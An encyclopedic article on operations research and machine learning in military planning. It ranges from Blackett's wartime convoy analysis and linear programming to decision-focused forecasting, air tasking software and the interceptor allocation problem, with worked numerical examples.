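# Operations research and machine learning in military decision support

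## What operations research is and how it came to work with machine learning

Operations research uses mathematical models and data to find the best use of limited resources. It began in Britain, where it is called operational research, as advice to armed forces. Armed forces still rely on it to decide how much fuel to send where, which aircraft should fly which mission, or how to divide interceptors among incoming missiles. Airlines now also use it to assign crews, and retailers use it to stock warehouses. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, has since been added to several parts of this work. The most recent addition is language models, which are AI models trained on text that can write plans, answer questions and produce code. In most of these uses, an officer decides whether to follow the software's recommendation.

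The name dates from 1938. According to Merrill, a retired naval engineer, an air-defence exercise that summer gave disappointing results, and A. P. Rowe, who ran the British radar station at Bawdsey, then proposed research into how people used the radar rather than into the radar itself. The US Navy followed in the spring of 1942 with a group under the physicist Philip Morse, which grew from seven scientists that May to 80 by the end of the war. Morse and a colleague, George Kimball, then wrote the field's first textbook, *Methods of Operations Research* (reprinted 2012). *Application of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning to Operations Research* (McKenzie, Abel and colleagues, 2025), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, still uses the textbook's definition of the field as a scientific method of giving executives "a quantitative basis for decisions regarding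 the operations under their control". Morse and Kimball held that the executive officer had the prerogative, and the responsibility, to add other factors to this quantitative basis.

### How large should a convoy be?

In 1942 Britain depended on merchant ships that crossed the Atlantic in convoys, each escorted by a handful of warships, while German submarines (U-boats) hunted them. Patrick Blackett, a physicist who led the Admiralty's operational research, compared the records of convoys of different sizes. Large convoys lost nearly the same number of ships as small ones, so each ship was safer in a large convoy. This contradicted Royal Navy doctrine, but Blackett recommended larger convoys and the Navy took his advice. McCue reports, in a review of the history *Blackett's War*, that Blackett made the recommendation only after asking himself which size of convoy he would want his own children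 to sail in.

American naval analysts found the same pattern in their own data on 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943, excluding stragglers. They set out their findings after the war in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*.

| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Average sinkings per convoy |
|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 |
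| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 |

A ship in the largest group ran about a third of the risk of a ship in the smallest, partly because a U-boat has to find a convoy before it can attack. A hundred ships sailing in two convoys give it only two chances of a sighting, instead of the hundred it would have if they sailed alone. Another British analyst explained the rest with geometry, but only after Blackett had his result. Merchant ships fill the inside of a convoy and escorts guard its edge. Four times as many ships cover four times the area, but the edge only doubles in length. Four times as many escorts are therefore twice as close together, and a U-boat has half the chance of slipping between them.

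All of this counts ships lost. Somebody who counted cargo delivered could reach a different answer from the same war. Ships in convoy wait in port for the others and then sail at the pace of the slowest, and the American analysts calculated that convoyed ships in the US coastal trade in June 1943 carried only 69 per cent of what they could have carried sailing alone. They then assumed monthly losses at sea of 4 per cent in convoy and 20 per cent outside it. On those figures the convoyed fleet would deliver more per month after about three months, but its total would not overtake that of the independent ships for six or seven. In a shorter war, sailing alone would have moved more goods. (Neither total counts the crews.)

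The geometry also assumes that a U-boat has to get inside the convoy or very close to it. In *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack*, Lloyd, MacKay and Price (2025) asked what would have happened if groups of U-boats had fired salvos into the mass of ships from long range. From that distance, a convoy four times as large looks twice as dense, so a torpedo not aimed at a particular ship is twice as likely to hit one, and the larger convoy is more dangerous for a given number of attacks. Their computer reconstruction of the battle around convoy SC107 in autumn 1942 gave 1.81 ships sunk per U-boat present, compared with 1.07 in the real battle. The figure depends on their judgement that the escorts, most of which lacked working radar, would have noticed nothing until the torpedoes struck. The Admiralty's anti-submarine staff had already described such an attack in September 1940, but the Germans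 never adopted it, so Blackett's advice remained sound.

### The parts of an optimisation model

Blackett compared a few options by hand. After the war, mathematicians learned to write such problems in a form that let a machine search across all the options. An optimisation model has four parts. The decisions are the quantities somebody can choose. The objective function is the single quantity to make as large or as small as possible. A constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, such as a limit on fuel, range or time. The data are the numbers that go into the other parts. A solver is a program that searches for the best plan that meets the constraints.

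In a linear program, the simplest kind of model, everything grows in proportion, so twice as many truck runs burn twice as much fuel. According to Schramm and Nicholas, who edited a collection of papers on military operations research, the word "programming" comes from defence budget programmes rather than computer code. They say the mathematician George Dantzig had these programmes in mind when he developed linear programming.

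An invented example is small enough to solve on paper. A depot has to supply a forward base before nightfall, by truck and by helicopter. A truck run delivers 5 tonnes, burns 100 litres of fuel and takes the loading crew 2 hours. A helicopter flight delivers 6 tonnes, burns 400 litres and takes the crew 1 hour. The depot has 4,000 litres of fuel and 24 crew-hours. Write *x* for the number of truck runs and *y* for the number of flights, and count fuel in hundreds of litres:

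- make 5*x* + 6*y* as large as possible (tonnes delivered)
- *x* + 4*y* ≤ 40 (fuel)
- 2*x* + *y* ≤ 24 (crew-hours)
- *x* and *y* cannot be negative

On a graph, the constraints enclose a four-sided area, and every point in it is a plan the depot could carry out. Because the objective function is linear, at least one best plan is at a corner, so checking the corners is enough.

| Truck runs | Flights | Fuel used (litres) | Crew-hours used | Tonnes delivered |
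|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 1,200 | 24 | 60 |
| 0 | 10 | 4,000 | 10 | 60 |
| 8 | 8 | 4,000 | 24 | 88 |

The best plan is eight runs and eight flights, which delivers 88 tonnes. This can also be proved without a graph. Adding the fuel constraint to twice the crew constraint gives (*x* + 4*y*) + 2(2*x* + *y*) = 5*x* + 6*y*, which cannot exceed 40 + 48 = 88, so no plan can deliver more than 88 tonnes. The multipliers, 1 and 2, are also the values of extra fuel and crew time. Near this plan, another 100 litres of fuel would allow 1 more tonne to be delivered to the base and another crew-hour would allow 2, which may interest a commander more than the plan itself.

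Truck runs must be whole numbers, and the example has a whole-number answer only because its figures were chosen to give one. When decisions must be whole numbers, a solver typically splits the problem into cases, calculates a bound for each, like the 88 tonnes in the example, and discards every case whose bound is worse than a plan it has already found. On a large problem this can take too long, and the user stops the solver early. It can still report an optimality gap, the largest amount by which its plan can fall short of the best possible one. If it stopped at eight runs and seven flights, which deliver 82 tonnes, the gap would be 6 tonnes, and the depot could decide whether to wait longer for a plan that might deliver up to 6 tonnes more.

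A solver takes its objective function as given, so a poorly chosen objective undermines the results. Naval Gazing's *Anti-Submarine Warfare* (2018) describes a wartime example involving anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships. The guns were expensive and shot down the attacker in only 4 per cent of attacks, which seemed to justify removing them. They stayed on the ships after analysts looked at ship losses instead of aircraft shot down. Firing back at a level bomber reduced a ship's chance of being sunk from 25 per cent to 10, because gunfire spoiled the bomber's aim.

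### Prediction, optimisation and simulation

A prediction estimates something unknown, such as tomorrow's demand for fuel, while optimisation chooses what to do. People easily confuse the two because a good prediction feels like most of a decision. The history of the air-dropped depth charge shows the risk of confusing them.

A depth charge is a canister of explosive set to go off at a chosen depth. Early in the war the Royal Air Force set its charges for 100 to 150 feet, because the average U-boat had been out of sight for some 50 seconds when the aircraft arrived and dived at about 2 feet per second, which would put it about 100 feet down. Yet according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), only about one attack in a hundred up to August 1941 had definitely sunk its target. The physicist E. J. Williams, who worked with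 Blackett, realised that a U-boat at 100 feet had also moved sideways to an unknown position, so a charge, lethal only within 15 to 20 feet, would probably miss. In about 40 per cent of attacks, however, the boat was still visible or had gone under less than 15 seconds before. Crews knew where those boats were, but their charges went off far beneath them. A shallow setting would therefore sink the most U-boats, even though the average U-boat was deep.

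According to Lancaster University, 7 per cent of attacks sank a U-boat in the second half of 1942, after the depth-charge setting had been reduced to 25 feet. It is hard to say how much of the rise was due to Williams's advice, because a fuse that worked at 25 feet arrived only in July 1942 and a stronger explosive had reached the squadrons in April. The value of wartime advice is generally hard to measure because commanders rarely change one thing at a time.

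In a simulation, the analyst fixes a plan, has a computer play it out many times with chance events drawn at random, and looks at the spread of results. This is usually called the Monte Carlo method, a name that goes back to the wartime atomic bomb project. In their reconstruction of convoy SC107, for example, Lloyd and his co-authors gave each torpedo a random aiming error and ran the salvo attack a hundred times. At the depot, an analyst could simulate sending out eight trucks and eight helicopters many times, with random breakdowns and fog, and count the tonnes that arrived. The results would show how fragile the plan was, but finding a better plan would require adding a search to the simulation.

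### Four places for machine learning

Machine learning can estimate inputs to the depot's model, such as how much fuel a truck burns and how much the base will consume. A program trained on past records can often forecast both better than a planning table can. McKenzie and colleagues write that such models are flexible and that their builders test them on records held back from training, but that a model fitted to data from ordinary operations may pick up a pattern that is not causal. The model may also face distribution shift, a difference between the conditions it was trained on and those in which it is used, as when a model trained on fuel records from peacetime exercises is used in wartime.

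Machine learning can also replace the solver or speed it up. A network trained on thousands of solved problems can predict a good plan for a new one in a fraction of a second. If the plan goes straight to the user, it comes without the solver's proof of how good it is. A solver that only uses the prediction to choose where to search first still checks the plan and provides that proof, in less time than it would take alone.

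Some problems keep changing, so they can't be solved just once. A dispatcher, for example, has to send a helicopter now without knowing where the next call will come from, and so needs a rule that covers every situation. Reinforcement learning produces such rules by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. Operations researchers had already been working on the same problem for decades, often under the name approximate dynamic programming.

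Finally, a language model can turn an officer's paragraph about trucks and helicopters into the inequalities above and pass them to a solver, or it can write the plan itself in prose. A plan written in prose comes with no proof that it is the best one. A solver will prove that its answer is best, but only for the inequalities it received, which may include some that the language model got wrong.

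### Decision support and the staff

A decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. The depot model would qualify, and so does the Maven Smart System, which US forces use to combine sensor data and pick out possible targets.

Military decision support usually serves a commander whose staff works through a fixed cycle. In the US Army's version, the staff receives a mission, analyses it and develops several courses of action, which are alternative plans that say who does what, where, when and with what. It plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses and compares the results. The commander approves one, the staff writes the orders, and the cycle starts again when events make those orders out of date. The staff mainly uses forecasts for the initial analysis, optimisers and language models to draft options, and simulations to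 play them through.

Decision support differs from an autonomous weapon, which US defence policy defines as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The calculation may be the same in both. A program that pairs interceptors with incoming missiles is decision support if an officer has to approve each pairing, and part of an autonomous weapon if the launcher fires without that approval. The distinction is less clear when the officer has only four seconds to approve.

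### What a proof covers

A solver can prove that no better plan exists for the depot's model, which a learned method usually cannot do. The depot can know that the learned method did well on a set of test problems, but that is weak evidence about tonight's problem if tonight is unusual. The solver's proof is a real advantage but a limited one, because neither method proves that the model fits the war. Suppose the enemy has mined the road and the eight trucks do not arrive. The proof that 88 tonnes is the most the depot can deliver is still correct for the model, but the base gets only 48 tonnes. The all-helicopter plan, which ranked well below the winner in the table, would have delivered 60. The purpose of validation is to find such problems by checking whether a model represents the real world well enough for its intended use.

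Commanders made this objection early. Air Marshal John Slessor opposed a recommendation by Blackett and Williams to send bombers after U-boats in the Bay of Biscay. He granted that statistics were invaluable but thought it dangerous to imagine that anyone could forecast a battle "by doing sums". McCue answers that the sums about the Bay proved more right than wrong. Both men have a point. Blackett and Williams had hundreds of similar encounters to count, and sinkings were easy to count accurately.

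In Vietnam the Americans had neither advantage. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961, had built up a Pentagon office for systems analysis, which extended operations research from the use of existing forces to the choice of which forces to buy. Progress was hard to see in a war without a front line, and the military command pursued attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. The body count became close to an objective function, and units that knew their superiors wanted a high number had reason to report one. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed army generals who had commanded in Vietnam, and most who replied said the counts were often inflated. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Alain Enthoven, who had headed the systems analysis office, and K. Wayne Smith defended the analysts. They wrote that the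 office had little say in how the war was fought, and that the problem was too little analysis of operations, not too much. Its analysts had pointed out that the enemy started most of the fighting and could therefore keep its losses to a level it could bear, so more American troops would not make attrition work. This is a good defence of the analysts but a weaker one of the department, which continued to collect body counts.

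## Forecasts that feed an optimiser: supply, maintenance and air tasking

The depot's model assumed that a truck carries 5 tonnes and that the crew has 24 hours to work. A real supply staff has to estimate many such figures, and it plans in four steps. It collects records of past use. A forecasting model turns the records into an estimate of what each unit will need, or of when a part will fail. A solver then computes a plan using the estimate as if it were fact, and an officer approves or changes the plan. Operations researchers call this predict-then-optimise. It is appealing largely because one team can build the forecast and another the optimiser, and each can test its own half. But errors at one step carry into the next, and a forecast that does well in its own test can still lead to a poor plan.

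### How much should a base stock?

Suppose a base orders radio batteries once a month. Each battery it is short costs 9, because somebody has to fly one in, and each battery left over costs 1. Monthly demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so it falls between 80 and 120 in about two months out of three. The forecaster correctly reports the average.

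An optimiser given only this average will order 100 batteries, and the base will run short in half of all months. One more battery would save 9 in a month when the base runs short and waste 1 in any other month. Each extra battery is therefore worth ordering until the chance of running short falls to one in ten, where the expected saving (0.1 × 9) equals the expected waste (0.9 × 1). On a bell curve that point is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, so the best order is about 126 batteries (100 + 1.28 × 20).

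| Batteries ordered | Chance of running short | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 80 |
| 120 | 16% | 37 |
| 126 | 10% | 35 |
| 150 | 1% | 50 |

If a forecaster had wrongly put the average at 120, the same optimiser would have ordered 120 and cut the base's costs by more than half. The worse forecast leads to a better decision because its error happens to be in the direction that costs less.

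A sounder remedy is to forecast the level that demand will exceed one month in ten, and to order that much. Liu (2026) derives the same rule in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial for operations researchers, and explains that an average is enough when the uncertain numbers only multiply the decisions in a linear objective, like the tonnes that each truck run delivers. An average is generally not enough when the uncertain numbers appear in the constraints, like the litres of fuel on hand, because a plan that needs the average amount of fuel may be impossible on half of all days. Much of a military planner's uncertainty belongs in the constraints, such as what units will need, which trucks will start and which roads will be open. Liu adds that with several products, sometimes no single set of forecast figures leads to the best order. The optimiser then needs the whole range of possible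 demands and their probabilities.

### Training a forecast on the cost of the decision

Decision-focused learning penalises a forecast for the shortcomings of the plan it leads to, rather than for its distance from what happened, as ordinary training does. For each past case, the computer finds the plan that the forecast would have produced and compares it with the best plan in hindsight. The decision loss is how much worse the forecast's plan would have performed on the optimiser's objective in the conditions that actually occurred.

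A forecast can be far off and still have a decision loss of zero. At the depot, eight truck runs and eight flights remain the best plan for any truckload between 1.5 and 12 tonnes, as long as the helicopter's load stays at 6. A forecaster who expects 10 tonnes per truck when the truth is 5 still chooses the best plan, though the base receives 88 tonnes instead of the expected 128. A forecast of 11 when the truth is 13 is closer, but the base receives 4 tonnes less than it could have, because the depot should have switched to twelve truck runs.

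Liu gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, measured on a scale from 0 to 8. The line that best fits the records puts the switch between routes at 4, but it should be at about 1. Another line fits much worse but puts the switch in nearly the right place. More records from the far end of the scale would improve the fit without changing the decision, so Liu recommends collecting data near the switching point.

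The depot example also shows why this kind of training is hard. A learning program usually improves a forecast through small adjustments, keeping those that reduce the loss. Here most small adjustments change nothing, because the plan stays the same until the forecast crosses a threshold, then changes abruptly. Researchers replace the decision loss with a smoother substitute, but many of their methods still have to solve the optimisation problem repeatedly during training. The method also discards information, because it treats all forecasts that lead to the same plan as equally good. According to Liu, it can outperform ordinary training when the forecasting model has the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, and can learn more slowly when the shape is right. A supply staff will rarely know which case applies to its own model, but it can train both ways and compare the costs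 of the resulting plans on records not used to train either version.

That comparison is useful only if next month resembles the records. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) addresses changing conditions with two algorithms that update the forecast after every decision. In the paper's simulations, they did better than two standard methods in both stable and changing conditions. However, they need the true costs after each decision, which are hard to get in a war. A convoy commander finds out what happened on the road the convoy took but may never find out what happened on the alternative route.

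### A field trial with medicines

The best recent evidence comes from a civilian supply system. Sierra Leone gives free medicines to pregnant women and young children, and its medical supplies agency sends stock to clinics and hospitals once a quarter. Until 2023 the agency decided how much to send each one mainly with a spreadsheet that forecast demand from average use over the previous three months. Officials estimated that about 42 per cent of requests went unfilled, and some clinics had too much of a medicine while others had none.

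Chung, Bayoh and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning*, replaced the spreadsheet with a forecasting model linked to an optimiser. The model learns from all facilities at once, so a clinic with few records can benefit from patterns at similar clinics, such as a rise in demand for malaria drugs in the rainy season. Decision-aware training gives extra weight to the facilities most likely to run short. The system then samples many possible levels of demand for each facility and solves a linear program to find the allocation that leaves the least demand unmet on average. Planners could override the allocation but mostly followed it.

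The government introduced the system in five randomly selected districts out of the country's 16. Chung and colleagues compared facilities there with a weighted average of facilities elsewhere that matched their earlier trends. Patients in the five districts received 19 per cent more of the medicines than the comparison predicted. The system costs $30 a month in server fees, and the government has since extended it to the whole country.

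Stockouts (periods when a facility has none of a product) fell by 4.6 per cent, which could be chance. Chung and colleagues reasonably reply that reducing stockouts was never the objective and would have been a bad one, because the easiest way to do it is to send nothing to a few of the busiest hospitals and fill the shelves everywhere else. A greater limitation is that the trial compared the whole package with a spreadsheet, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from decision-aware training and how much from cleaner data or a better ordinary forecast.

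An army could copy most of this to supply fuel or spare parts in a quiet theatre. Resupply under attack would require more, because each convoy's losses change what the next one should do.

### Gaps in the records

Sierra Leone's records also had a flaw that any supply system will share. They show what a facility used, which is less than it needed whenever stock ran out. Statisticians call this censoring. If the base in the battery example needs 130 and has 100, it records 100. Suppose it always orders its average recorded use. It starts at 100 and records about 92 a month, because recorded use in high-demand months is cut off at 100. It then orders 92, records about 87, and keeps ordering less although demand has not changed.

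Chung and colleagues excluded months with stockouts from the training data. On its own this would introduce another bias, since demand may be highest in those months. They therefore pulled the forecasts for places with poor data towards a cruder estimate based on how many people live within reach of each facility. The military equivalent would be a planning table that allows a set number of litres per vehicle per day, which is also crude but does not depend on anyone's reports.

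How an analyst should handle a missing record depends on why it is missing, as McKenzie and colleagues explain. If a fuel sensor fails at random, the analyst can drop the incomplete records and lose only some precision. If older trucks report less often, the analyst can fill their gaps with data from old trucks that did report. Gaps are hardest to handle when they depend on the missing number itself, as when the artillery units that fire the most are too busy to report how many shells they have left. Filling their gaps from the reports of quieter units would underestimate demand where it is highest. The analyst then has to model why reports go missing, or try several assumptions and see whether the plan changes.

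A complete record can also be out of date. An artillery unit that fires 200 shells a day has 200 fewer than yesterday's report shows. If every figure has a timestamp, software can subtract the likely use since then and widen the range of its forecast as the report ages. Without one, a planner reading a spreadsheet can't tell how old a figure is. The Sierra Leone government often worked from old requests because it had too little time to collect new ones, and an army at war will have even less time to do so.

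Such problems may limit military machine learning more than the choice of algorithm does. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a dissertation by a former naval officer, concludes this from work on several techniques. In one of its studies, a model for reading sonar images failed because the sensor data were poor.

### The optimiser's curse

Even with good records, the plan a staff chooses tends to fall short of its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favours plans that were overestimated. Suppose a staff compares ten plans, each truly worth 50 on some scale. Its estimates err by a standard deviation of 10, and are too high as often as too low. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 65, so the staff picks a plan it expects to deliver about 65 and gets 50.

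Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It grows with the number of options. By the paper's multiples, the winner would appear to be worth about 58.5 if there were three plans and about 70 if there were thirty. The effect shrinks as the plans' true values move further apart, because a much better plan doesn't need luck to come first. This pattern still held after Smith and Winkler corrected an error in their simulation in 2007. A solver may compare millions of plans, but many of them share the same inputs, so their errors rise and fall together and the effect is smaller than it would be if the errors were independent. The errors still matter, because if a forecast makes one road look faster than it is, the solver will send more trucks down it.

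The correction is to pull each estimate towards what plans of this sort are usually worth:

corrected value = *m* + (estimate − *m*) × *s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

Here *m* is the usual value, *s* is the standard deviation of the plans' true values, and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimation error. If *m* is 50 and both *s* and *e* are 10, the fraction is one half, and an estimate of 65 becomes 57.5. In the example of ten equal plans, *s* is zero, so every estimate correctly becomes 50.

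The correction changes what the commander should expect but leaves the ranking of plans the same, unless some estimates are more reliable than others, in which case it can change the choice. For example, a second plan might have an estimate of only 62 but an error of 5 instead of 10. Its fraction is 0.8 and its corrected value is 59.6, which puts it ahead of the plan that started at 65. A daring, untried plan would usually lose ground to a familiar one in this way.

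*m* and *s* are hard to find. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) explains that a wrong starting assumption leaves some of the bias in place. For example, if the staff believes that plans are usually worth 60, it will correct an estimate of 65 only to 62.5. The best source for both numbers is a record of what the staff expected of earlier plans and how each turned out, and a headquarters without one has little basis for the correction.

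### Two proposals: ammunition and air tasking

In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) work through how US forces might apply the whole chain to two large planning jobs. They write that the systems they propose "do not exist", although some of the parts may be in development.

Their smaller case is the supply of shells and rockets to army artillery. The Maven Smart System has made it faster to find targets and assign them to guns, so the guns may now run out of ammunition sooner. A staff resupplies them in four steps:

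1. It forecasts how much each unit will fire, from the planned targets and the pace of operations.
2. It collects reports of what each unit has left and expects to need over the next 24 to 72 hours. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.
3. It checks the figures by hand, finds out what the supply points hold, and writes an order.
4. It plans the deliveries, which means finding trucks, crews and passable roads and agreeing the route with every commander whose area it crosses.

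Maven already contains the targets for the first step. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that if it also had data on stocks and trucks and a live map of the roads, it could keep a draft order up to date and produce a delivery plan in minutes.

The larger example is the joint air tasking cycle, which a US headquarters uses to plan each day's flights. Each cycle takes 72 hours, a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War, and several cycles overlap to produce a new plan every day.

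| Stage | Hours before the flying day | Work of the staff | Proposed software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 72–60 | Turn the commander's aims into directions for the air force | None |
| Targets | 60–36 | Develop, propose and rank targets | One current list for all headquarters |
| Weapons | 48–18 | Choose weapons and aircraft for each target | Gathers the facts; people still choose |
| Allocation | 48–18 | Assign and time aircraft, crews and tankers | Drafts the schedule |
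| Orders | 18–12 | Write out call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times | Drafts the documents |

The target list closes 36 hours before the flying day. Adding a target after that means taking aircraft from another mission, which frees one tanker, overloads another and leaves an escort with no aircraft to protect. The staff can rarely work through these changes in time. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco include one person who saw how often this frustrated the American commander, General Tommy Franks, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A few aircraft wait on alert for urgent targets, but far too few to handle several dozen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could draft an allocation in minutes. Review and revision would bring the total to perhaps a few hours, compared with the 12 to 18 hours that a 2005 Air Force dissertation implies.

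Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco base their confidence in the software on parcel companies, which schedule enormous numbers of deliveries a day, and describe the mathematics as the same. The comparison seems too generous. A parcel van can arrive ten minutes late without affecting any other van, but a strike aircraft, its escort, its jammer and its tanker have to meet. Constraints that tie vehicles together in time make a schedule much harder to optimise. They concede that parcel companies don't deliver off-road or under fire, and that adapting the software will take significant work.

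They are more persuasive about data, which they consider the main obstacle. In one of their examples, a target requires four cruise missiles of a certain type. The software finds a squadron with two free pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. It cannot check whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile, because the squadron keeps that information, so somebody has to call and ask. Ground crews know which aircraft will be ready, and depot staff know what is in stock. Each group keeps the information in its own spreadsheets or slides, as administrative records that nobody expected a planner to need within the hour.

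If a solver has incomplete data on pilots' qualifications and treats every pilot as qualified, it will produce an optimal schedule that the squadron cannot fly. If it schedules only the pilots whose qualifications are confirmed, it will leave usable aircraft on the ground.

Some of the reasons for holding data back are good ones. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that owners worry that outsiders will misread their figures, overlook the data's limitations or find mistakes. They recommend involving the owners in deciding how the software uses the data. Orders to share data have not worked well on their own. A Pentagon review called for common data standards about twenty years ago, and since then the forces have become much better at sharing intelligence and the positions of their own units, but have made little progress with data on ammunition stocks, truck drivers and pilots' qualifications.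 In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense again directed every part of the department to open up its data.

### Results from tools in use

Tanker planning has the clearest figures of any part of the air tasking cycle. Planners at the US air operations centre in Qatar used to work out on whiteboards which tanker would refuel which aircraft, and where. In 2017 they began using an application called Jigsaw. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Air Force seeks to accelerate efficiency*, Jigsaw cut daily scheduling work from 8–12 hours to 4. It also made tanker use 3.6 per cent more efficient, which saved 1.8 tanker flights a day.

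The fuel savings are less certain. Federal News Network reported a saving of about 200,000 gallons a week, or about 10 million a year. Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit that developed Jigsaw, puts the total saving at more than $500 million. If fuel costs $5 a gallon, saving that much at the reported rate would take nearly ten years, so the larger figure must rest on a higher cost per gallon or bigger savings in other years. All these numbers come from the Air Force, which owns the tool, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the software's effect from changes in how much the aircraft flew.

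Jigsaw saved the 200,000 gallons before it could plan automatically. Officials were still adding that feature and hoped it would increase the savings up to fivefold. The early gains therefore came largely from replacing a whiteboard with a shared digital plan that people still drew up themselves. This fits the CSET argument that the data come first.

Newer tools, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Aerial Refueling Optimization Engine*, do optimise. The laboratory explains that traditional tools schedule the aircraft that need fuel before they schedule the tankers. This makes the calculation easier but can waste tankers. For example, two flights that need fuel at noon in different places require two tankers. Delaying one flight by half an hour might let a single tanker serve both, but a program that has already fixed the flight times cannot find that plan.

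US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, has concentrated on the start of the chain. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, it put data specialists next to the staff in its operations centre. They built about 33 applications in two weeks, aiming to produce the first version of each within 24 hours, according to Vincent's (2026) interview with Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*. One application searched diplomatic cables for news that might affect bases or overflight rights. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the past day's movements for the commander, including how many were late. Samuelson said this task had previously occupied four or five people for hours.

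These two applications summarise records and leave the planning to the staff. They could appear so quickly partly because the command had already put its aircraft and cargo data into Maven. The 15-second figure measures only speed. To check the summaries' accuracy, the command would have to compare a sample of them with the movement records and count the late flights that the software missed.

Predictive maintenance has been an official aim for much longer. Sensors record vibration, temperature or wear, a model estimates when a part will fail, and a planner decides when to replace it. Replacing the part too early wastes its remaining life, and replacing it too late can ground an aircraft or cause an accident. As with the batteries, the right moment depends on the ratio of the two costs as well as on the average life of the part.

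The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on predictive maintenance in 2002. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Military Readiness* (2022) that the services had begun pilot programmes but did not regularly replace parts on the basis of forecasts. The report includes cases in which a forecast may have prevented an accident, on the Apache helicopter and the F/A-18 fighter. Forecasts are of little use to mechanics who cannot order parts early, and GAO found that the services were only starting to let units order a part before the old one broke.

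The services told GAO that they generally lacked the measures to evaluate the results. By January 2026 they had carried out nine of GAO's 16 recommendations, mostly by naming a responsible office or writing a plan. Six of the seven still open are for the Army, the Marine Corps and the Air Force to set measurable goals for predictive maintenance and monitor its results. Only the Navy has done both. The Army expects its first formal predictive maintenance programmes in fiscal year 2027 and plans to start monitoring results once the systems are in the field.

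## Assigning scarce resources: the interceptor allocation problem

A ship under missile attack has only the interceptors on board, and its crew must divide them among the incoming missiles before the first one arrives. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Manne introduced it in 1958, according to *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, and much of the work since then has focused on the defender's version, in which the weapons are interceptors and the targets are the threats they try to stop.

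The calculation needs forecasts of how much damage each threat would do if it got through and how likely each interceptor is to stop it. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that come first, in which software estimates what each approaching object is and how likely it is to hit something the defender wants to protect, and then selects the threats to engage.

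### The formula and a small case

Write *V*ⱼ for the damage that threat *j* would do and *p*ᵢⱼ for the probability that interceptor *i* stops it. The decision *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if interceptor *i* goes to threat *j* and 0 if it does not. The model is:

- make Σⱼ *V*ⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − *p*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ) as small as possible (expected damage)
- Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every interceptor *i* (each one can go to only one threat)

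The sign Π works like Σ but multiplies instead of adding. For each threat, the formula multiplies the chances that each interceptor sent against it misses, which gives the chance that the threat gets through. It then multiplies that chance by the damage the threat would do and adds up the results for all threats.

Suppose a crew has three identical interceptors. Threat A endangers 10 lives (or any other unit of value) and threat B endangers 6. Each interceptor stops A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.7, depending on which it is fired at. If the crew fires all three, it has four possible plans. The last two columns give the expected loss for two possible errors in the forecast.

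| Interceptors on A | Interceptors on B | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if the chance of stopping A is 0.3 | Loss if A is a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 6.64 | 9.43 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 3.40 | 6.70 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.54 | 7.54 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.16 | 10.16 | 0.16 |

The best plan assigns two interceptors to A and one to B. Its expected loss is 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.3 = 3.4.

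The depot's linear program cannot express this problem directly, because it adds up fixed values and an interceptor's value depends on what else the crew fires at the same threat. The eighth truck run at the depot delivered as much as the first, but the first interceptor fired at A prevents 6 units of expected damage, the second 2.4 and the third 0.96, because a later interceptor matters only if the earlier ones miss.

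A simple way to find a plan is to assign each interceptor in turn to the threat where it prevents the most damage. In the example, this greedy rule chooses A (6), then B (4.2), then A again (2.4), which is the best plan. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003) note in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem* that the rule always finds the best plan when the interceptors are identical. When they differ, it can fail badly. Suppose two other threats, C and D, endanger 10 each. One interceptor stops C with probability 0.9 and D with probability 0.8, while the other stops C with probability 0.8 but D with only 0.1. The greedy rule sends the first interceptor to C, preventing an expected loss of 9, and the second to D, preventing only 1, so the remaining expected loss is 10. Swapping the two assignments reduces it to 4.

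### Wrong probabilities and wrong values

If one interceptor stops A with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6, assigning two interceptors to A and one to B is still the best allocation, so the decision loss is zero. But the expected loss is 6.7, nearly double the forecast of 3.4. The same allocation is best for any probability between about 0.15 and 0.85, and the expected loss falls from 9.0 to 2.0 over that range. A commander who believes the forecast will be far too confident and may turn down help that the ship needs.

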